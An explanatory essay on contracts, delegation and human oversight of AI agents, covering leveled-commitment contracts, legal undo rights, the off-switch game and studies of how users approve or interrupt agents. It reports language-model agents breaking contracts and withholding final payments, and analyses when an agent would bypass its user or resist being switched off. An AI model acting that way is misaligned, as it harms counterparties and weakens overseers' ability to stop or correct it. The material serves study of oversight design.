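The withdrawal creates a total gain of 1 but leaves the other party 1 worse off. The penalty only moves money between them, so it changes the total only if it changes whether the agent withdraws. A penalty of 6 would prevent this withdrawal and lose the gain. With a penalty of 3, the agent would also withdraw for an offer worth 3.5, and the two parties together would lose 0.5.

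A penalty of 4, equal to the other party's loss, would lead the agent to withdraw only when the total gain is positive. But the parties have to estimate that loss when they sign, and it may grow as the other party buys materials or turns down work. Sandholm and Lesser mention penalties that rise with time, but their analysis keeps them fixed.

The other party might still accept a penalty of 3 if the contract price makes up for it. If there is a 20 per cent chance of the better offer, the right to withdraw is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the first agent and costs the other party 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the first agent pays 0.3 more for the contract, both expect to gain 0.1.

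The parties could instead write a contingency contract, which lists future events and what each party must do if they happen. Sandholm and Lesser see three difficulties with this. The parties may not know every relevant event, there may be too many combinations of events to manage, and one party may be able to lie about an event that the other can't observe. Under leveled commitment, an agent that wants to leave doesn't have to prove its reason.

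The right to withdraw can also make a deal possible when no binding contract would suit both sides. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a buyer who needs a task done expects to find another supplier at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely. The supplier expects another buyer to offer between 0 and 110. On average, the buyer would pay 50 elsewhere and the supplier would receive 55, so no fixed price suits both.

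They can still agree on a price of 52.5, with the buyer paying a penalty of 30 if it leaves and the supplier paying 20 if it does. Each will then leave if it receives a good enough offer. Including penalties, the buyer expects to pay about 45.8 instead of 50, and the supplier expects to receive about 61.7 instead of 55.

### Waiting for the other side to withdraw

A party that wants to leave may stay in the hope that the other will leave first. It would then be free without paying a penalty, and would receive the other party's penalty. In the same example, the supplier has to announce its decision before the buyer, and neither knows what the other has been offered.

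If the supplier has an outside offer of 80, it would get 80 − 20 = 60 by withdrawing, which is better than the contract price of 52.5. But the buyer will withdraw if it finds a price below 52.5 − 30 = 22.5, which has a probability of 22.5 per cent. The supplier would then receive 80 from its new customer and a penalty of 30. By waiting, it expects

0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5 = 65.4

so it stays in the contract. Without this motive, the supplier would leave for any offer above 72.5. With it, the supplier leaves only for an offer above about 87.

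Both parties can lose from this. Suppose the buyer's best outside price is 40. It won't withdraw, because 40 plus the penalty of 30 is more than 52.5, so the contract continues and the buyer pays the supplier 52.5. If the supplier had withdrawn, it would have ended up with 60, and the buyer would have paid 40 and received 20, for a net cost of 20.

The buyer has no reason to wait in this version, because it already knows the supplier's decision. If each must decide without knowing what the other will do, both have a reason to wait. Sandholm and Lesser prove that, even with such waiting, the right to withdraw can raise both parties' expected payoffs. Their proofs assume that both parties know the probabilities of each other's offers, and that these offers are independent.

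The penalty also goes only to the other party to the contract. If the withdrawal in the first example also cost a subcontractor 2, the total gain of 1 would become a loss of 1. Neither the withdrawing agent nor the subcontractor's client would have to take that loss into account unless another contract required it to.

Agents also have to pay the penalty when they leave, and current language models can't be relied on to keep their side of a deal. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as customers and suppliers in simulated 11-week contracts, mainly for catering. When told simply to maximise their own payoff, the models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment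 after the supplier had delivered everything.

These agents were breaking their contracts, which had no agreed price for leaving. The models broke them about as often when the contracts were easy to fulfil. Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that the parties would deal with each other again, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. That is still high enough to justify having a third party hold the penalty from the start. The models also wrote no contingency clauses for bad luck, such as spoiled ingredients, unless prompted.

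### Undoing work along a chain of agents

An agent may pass part of its work to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third. For example, a user might ask agent A to organise a workshop. A hires B to arrange lunch, and B hires C to order the food. If the user cancels the workshop, each party can undo only part of the arrangement.

| Party | What it can undo | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
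| User | The request to A | A |
| A | The workshop booking and the contract with B | B, the venue and the attendees |
| B | The contract with C and its own preparations | C |
| C | The food order, if the shop still allows it | The shop, then B |

When a user's agent A delegates to agent B, and B delegates to agent C, A usually can't tell C directly to stop. In the framework proposed in Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), A has no contract with C, and B may not want A to know who its supplier is. The instruction to stop therefore has to pass through B, while C continues to spend money. If each of the three agents takes 20 minutes to act on the message, C cancels the order an hour after the user's decision.

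Agents have to report the result back up the chain. C might have cancelled the bread but not the cake, and A needs that information before it can tell the user what the cancellation cost. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the software coordinating agents keep a record of outstanding commitments as well as the progress of the work. Otherwise, A may cancel the workshop and fail to notify B.

Withdrawing access too early can make a reversal harder. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent give its subcontractor only the permissions the subtask needs, and that the system revoke permissions along the whole chain if an agent behaves suspiciously. This is sensible protection against further harm, but if C loses access to the shop's website before cancelling the food, somebody else will have to cancel it. In an ordinary cancellation, C should undo its work before losing access.

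The framework also calls for contracts that protect both sides, with agreed compensation for cancelled tasks. To avoid a loss, each agent must charge a cancellation fee that covers its own wasted work and the fee it owes to any agent it hired. Suppose a user hires A, A hires B, and B hires C. If cancelling wastes work worth 4 for C, 1 for B and 1 for A, then C must charge B 4, B must charge A 5, and A must charge the user 6. If A agreed to charge the user only 3 before it hired B, A will lose 3.

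When the work itself goes wrong, liability follows the same contracts. If C orders food that makes people ill, A claims against B, and B claims against C. B can't avoid responsibility by blaming C, because B is supposed to check C's work and give A a signed report of the result. A therefore depends on B's checking as well as on C's work.

Tomašev and colleagues would also give each client a fixed period to dispute finished work. The worker puts up a deposit, and the client has to match it to make a challenge. If the parties can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of people or AI agents decides. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B needs a longer period to challenge C than A has to challenge B. If A has 48 hours but B has only 24, and A complains after 30 hours, B can no longer recover the money from C's deposit.

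For long chains, the framework adds "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. The first option gives the user one party to claim against, while the second gives the user a chance to prevent the action. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks. They also propose that the system can automatically reassign a reversible task that fails, but should stop the work or bring in a person when an irreversible and critical task fails.

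These rules are a design proposal, and they assume that the agents at every link have compatible contracts. In the workshop example, the shop may not have agreed to any of the rules. If it hasn't, whether C can return the food depends on the shop's terms and the law.

### Rights against the operator and against the other party

A legal right to challenge an AI system's decision usually applies to the organisation operating the system and does not by itself cancel a deal with somebody else. If a user's agent books the wrong hotel, the user might have a claim against the agent's developer, but the hotel can still insist on payment unless its terms or another law allow the user to cancel.

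| Rule | Who can use it | Whom it binds | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | The person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Mainly the system's provider | A system that lets the overseer reject or reverse its output |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A person subject to certain fully automated decisions | The organisation responsible for the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest it |
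| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | An individual who made an error with another party's electronic agent | The other party to the deal | Escape from the erroneous transaction, under conditions |
| EU consumer withdrawal right | A consumer who buys at a distance | The trader | Cancellation within 14 days, with exceptions |

Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that an overseer be able to decide not to use a high-risk system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This is a requirement for the system's design, so an organisation can't meet it just by writing a procedure that says a person will check, as the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. The article also doesn't give the person affected by the output a right to have it changed.

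The duty does not apply yet, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary calendar or shopping assistant would usually fall outside both groups.

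Even when the duty applies, reversing an output may not undo its consequences. A recruiter may be able to overturn a system's rejection of a job applicant, but if the employer has already hired someone else, the new hire has also relied on that decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of a loan. If the organisation relies on the person's explicit consent, or on the decision being necessary for a contract, Article 22(3) entitles the person to at least human intervention, a chance to express their view, and a chance to contest the decision. If another law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

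The organisation must reconsider the decision but need not change it. If a bank runs the system and would also make the loan, the applicant's right against the operator is also a right against the prospective lender. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act's new dates took effect.

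**Errors with another party's agent.** The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law, and every US state except New York had enacted a version by 2021. Section 10 covers mistakes an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 40 bottles instead of 4 on an automated shopping site. The individual can avoid the transaction if the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the mistake, they must promptly notify the seller and take reasonable steps to return the goods, and they must not have benefited from them. The seller's terms can't remove this right.

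The shopper therefore does not have this right if a confirmation page lets them correct the number. The section also covers only a mistake "made by the individual", so it does not obviously help a user who asked for 4 bottles but whose own agent ordered 40. If the right does not apply, the outcome depends on the contract and other law, including the law of mistake.

EU law comes closest to a general right to undo a purchase. A consumer who buys online can normally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the consumer or an agent made the mistake. For goods, the period runs from delivery. The trader refunds the price and standard delivery, while the consumer usually pays to send the goods back. Since 19 June 2026, traders have also had to provide a withdrawal function on the websites and apps where consumers make these contracts.

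This right to withdraw resembles a leveled commitment contract in which the law sets the consumer's penalty at roughly the cost of postage and gives the trader no matching right to leave. The exceptions cover many cases in which a late withdrawal would leave the trader with something it can't resell, such as food that spoils quickly, goods made to order and hotel rooms for specific dates. The United States has no equivalent federal right for ordinary online purchases. Its three-day cooling-off rule covers certain sales at a buyer's home or a seller's temporary location.

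## How the power to overrule changes what agents and users do

The power to reverse a decision can affect behaviour even when nobody uses it. A shopper may order more freely because the law lets her return things, and an employee may put less work into a proposal that his manager will probably reject. Economists have studied the employee's problem since the 1990s. AI researchers have asked the related question of when a software agent would have reason to stop its user from overruling it.

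### Why frequent overruling discourages research

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows too little about the options, she does best to accept his proposal, and he then has the real authority.

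In their model, both sides can put effort into finding out which of several projects is worthwhile. If the superior becomes informed, she picks her favourite, whatever he proposes. If only the subordinate becomes informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. His research therefore decides the outcome only when she has learned nothing, so the more she investigates, the less reason he has to do so. He increases his probability e of becoming informed until

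(1 − E)b = g′(e)

where E is the probability that the superior is informed, b is what his favourite project is worth to him, and g′(e) is the cost to him of a little more effort.

In an invented example, b is 1 and g′(e) is e, so e = 1 − E. The superior's favourite project is worth 10 to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 8 to her on average.

| Superior is informed (E) | Subordinate is informed (e) | Value to the superior, before her own effort |
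|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 7.1 |
| 40% | 60% | 6.9 |
| 60% | 40% | 7.3 |
| 80% | 20% | 8.3 |

She is worse off investigating a moderate amount than not investigating at all. If she raised E from 20 to 60 per cent and he kept working as hard as before, the value would rise from 7.1 to 8.6. Because he cuts back, it rises only to 7.3, and she still has to do the extra investigation.

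This result depends on nobody knowing in advance which project is best. If both sides already know what counts as misconduct, such as embezzling money, closer checking makes the subordinate behave better.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement much like letting an agent act and allowing reversal. The subordinate needs no prior approval, but the superior can stop his project later at a large loss to herself. If she would lose 5 by stopping it, she will do so when a better project would gain her 8, but not when it would gain her 3. The subordinate shows more initiative than if he needed approval for everything, and less than if she could never intervene. Her loss from stopping the project protects his initiative, so an undo button that she could press at almost no loss would remove that protection.

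A boss could instead promise not to interfere. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that a contract can't secure this promise, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. She will keep her word only if breaking it would leave her worse off in the long run. A set of notes on the paper, *Baker Gibbons Murphy (1999)* (2010), states this condition for a version of the model in which the subordinate never trusts her again after she breaks a promise.

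Suppose a boss has promised not to overrule her subordinate, and he makes a bad decision. If she accepts it, she loses 4 now but keeps his trust, which is worth 1 to her in every later period. If she discounts the future at 10 per cent per period, his trust is worth 1/0.1 = 10 today, so she keeps the promise. At 30 per cent it is worth only about 3.3, so she overrules him.

### Which premises carry over to software agents

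The subordinate in these models bears the burden of his own research and benefits personally when his favourite project goes ahead. Neither is usually true of a software agent. The user or the developer pays for a long search, and either can instruct the agent to search thoroughly. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions also has no record of how often its user overruled it, so a promise to stop overruling it would achieve little.

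Training could bring back the problem of agents making less effort when they are often overruled. Suppose a developer rewards an agent when its proposal goes ahead and penalises it for long searches. If the people giving feedback replace most proposals regardless of quality, training will favour short searches. The company behind an agent can also make less effort, as an employee might, because it has little reason to improve its hotel search if users usually discard the results.

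Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate whose aims differ from his superior's may withhold information that would help her investigate. An agent that earns commission from one hotel may do the same to its user, whether or not it has any reason to avoid effort.

The distinction between formal and real authority carries over most directly. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give a subordinate real authority. A user who has to approve dozens of commands while doing other work faces both, and may keep the right to decide but have little influence over the decision.

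### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) removes the conflict of interest. Its robot aims only to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting her, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of

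0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being good, in which case it is worth 10, and stopping it is worth 0. A human with perfect judgment would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains from leaving its off switch alone because it learns something about the action's value from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

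Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at rate e. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With these symmetrical stakes, the limit equals that chance whenever the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad.

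| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear idea of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

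Their own model of human error is more realistic than a fixed rate because it accounts for people making more mistakes when little is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time, but an action worth 10 only about 12 per cent. At an error rate of 12 per cent, the robot in the example should defer if it is 60 per cent confident but not if it is 90 per cent confident.

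Later analyses reach similar conclusions about the robot's confidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that a robot has less incentive to let an irrational human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

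This makes the user's power to overrule depend on the agent's confidence in its own judgment. As in the flight example, an overconfident agent will ignore a user who is more reliable than it is. A designer who doubts that confidence has a good reason to put the off switch beyond the agent's control, even if the agent is supposed to share the user's aims.

The original game also assigns no cost to the human's attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns costs to both asking and overseeing. In a simple case, an agent that has noticed a warning sign subtracts the cost of overseeing from the harm avoided, then multiplies the result by the chance that the user would want to stop it. It should ask only if the product exceeds the cost of asking. If the harm is 10, overseeing costs 1, asking costs 2 and the chance is 0.4, the product is 0.4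 × (10 − 1) = 3.6, which is more than 2, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 0.2, the product is 1.8, which is less than 2, so it should go ahead without asking.

### When each side has private information

A user who judges perfectly from the facts she has can still lack a fact that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that obtains code for deleting files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0.

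| User's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the agent always asks "Shall I run it?" and adds nothing, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

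The agent and user do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Their average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Even though the user is perfectly rational, both are better off on average when the agent bypasses the user on legacy code, because legacy code does little harm on the wrong system.

The agent could also tell the user which type of code it has. She would then approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. A designer may therefore do better to improve the question than to let the agent skip it.

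Partial improvements in information or communication are less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the user more information, or opening a limited channel of communication, makes the agent defer less under the best joint plan. Their model assumes that the two sides share the same aims, interact once and can consult each other without penalty. It describes ideal behaviour and provides no evidence about whether current agents reason this way.

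### Why people value a small amount of control

Most people want some say in what an AI system does. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* reports a 2019 survey by Lubars and Tan covering 100 tasks. About 500 people rated tasks they might do themselves, and about 500 rated tasks they might ask someone else to do. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task, and the most popular arrangement was for a person to lead and the AI to assist. Each task received only about five ratings from each group, and the respondents had not used today's agents.

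In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested how much control people need before they will rely on an algorithm. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts of students' standardised test scores, and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. In the first experiment, about a third chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three quarters chose it if they could make limited changes.

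The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second experiment, roughly 70 per cent chose it whether they could change its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentile points, compared with just under half of those who could not change them. Participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model.

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in an economic experiment and again found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. Letting them influence the algorithm's inputs had a much weaker effect. A user may therefore care more about changing the hotel an agent has picked than about setting the weights it uses in its search.

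The power to change a choice can also make people less happy with it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) had photography students make two prints and give one away. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, and others could not. Those who could not swap later liked their print more. People did not foresee this, and many preferred having the option to swap.

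Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster proposed an explanation in *Keeping One's Options Open* (2011): reversible choices remain mentally unfinished. Their experiments supported this idea, though they did not directly repeat the photography study. People who could still change a decision kept thinking about it, which left them with less working memory for other tasks.

Neither study involved an agent choosing for somebody else. Being content with a final choice also doesn't help a user much if the agent has booked a hotel in the wrong city. The finding is more relevant to choices between good options, such as two equally suitable restaurants, where a long reversal window might prolong the user's doubts without preventing a mistake.

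### How users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users had to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic interprets the pattern as people moving from approving each step to watching and intervening. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need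 more correction.

On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it. This doesn't show that it asked at the right moments, because the count would be the same if many of its questions were unnecessary.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It estimated that 73 per cent had some human involvement and that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent figure is probably too high.

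Even though few actions are irreversible, many tasks could include one. If each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would include at least one about 55 per cent of the time. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that figure. The actual share of tasks can't be calculated from this sample because Anthropic could not connect separate actions into complete tasks.

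Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users had approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, so this alone is weak evidence of carelessness. In a more revealing controlled study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

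| Who reviewed the dangerous command | Commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode, an automatic check | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to check automated recommendations similarly came to accept them without real scrutiny.

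Adding human approval to the automatic check would have helped very little in this test, because the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Willison, an outside commentator, accepts that the automatic check is better than constant requests for approval but notes that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to dismiss easily, and asking first prevents few mistakes if users approve nearly everything.

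Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. But users can also judge a plan against their own aims, while a single command may mean little to them.

### Regret after a successful task

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied users who could watch an agent but had no chance to approve its final step. Twenty computer science students each used OpenClaw for five tasks, which took 25 to 30 minutes altogether. They could see the agent's messages and a terminal that showed its work on the files. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures.

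| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised this in their written comments, and 18 wanted a preview. Watching the agent had not helped them, because it did not pause to let them stop it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which means that users regret letting the agent act even though it made no error.

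The task instructed students to have the agent draft and send the email, so in the ordinary sense the agent was authorised to send it. One student acknowledged having asked for the email to be sent but still thought the agent should have waited for a review. A request like "Write to my professor and send it" can therefore include an unstated expectation of seeing the draft.

The evidence for regret without error is also weaker than the name suggests. Students rated the email task lowest for both success and trust, so some may have disliked the email itself. The researchers identified regret from written comments, and none of the rating scales measured it. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and OpenClaw's failure to show a preview was specific to that setup.

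Pochampally and colleagues argue that students reacted to the fact that an email to a professor can't be undone and is seen by someone else, as well as to its stakes. The researchers had labelled choosing a file for submission as the task with the highest stakes, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first. In that task, though, the agent only identified the file, and the student could still check it before submitting it. The comparison shows that people distinguish advice from action, but it can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the social awkwardness of sending a professor a bad email.

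An unexpected action can bother people even when it is easy to undo. In the scheduling task, eight students remarked that the agent had written a file to their folder without telling them. They could have deleted it in a second, but only once they knew it was there.

### Feeling in control and being in control

These results support the sceptical view that partial control makes people comfortable with an agent without giving them much influence over it. In the forecasting experiments, people were about as willing to use a model they could adjust by 2 points as one they could adjust by 10. Some of the students who guided Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm did not realise that it had taken over. The testers in Anthropic's study could have refused every dangerous command but approved most of them.

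One reply is that a feeling of control can be useful. Being able to make small adjustments led participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study to use a model that forecast better than they did. This defence holds only if the system is good. A hotel agent that earns commission could gain users' trust in the same way, by letting them adjust its price limit by £5, but they would end up with worse hotels.

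Even a small amount of control can affect the outcome. In the firefighting game, players who could choose only among the AI's best-scoring options did slightly better than the AI alone. A cap on an agent's spending limits the effect of its bias even if the user never looks at individual purchases.

Users who rarely intervene may still have control over an agent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, when reversal is costly, a superior leaves most projects alone and stops only those that would lose her a lot. A user who rejects 3 per cent of an agent's actions has substantial control if those are the harmful ones, but very little if they are chosen at random.

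Developers can find out which is the case by planting mistakes, as the vendor did in Anthropic's study, and counting how many users stop them. They could test an undo button the same way, by having an agent misfile a few harmless test documents and counting how many users notice and restore them before the reversal window closes.
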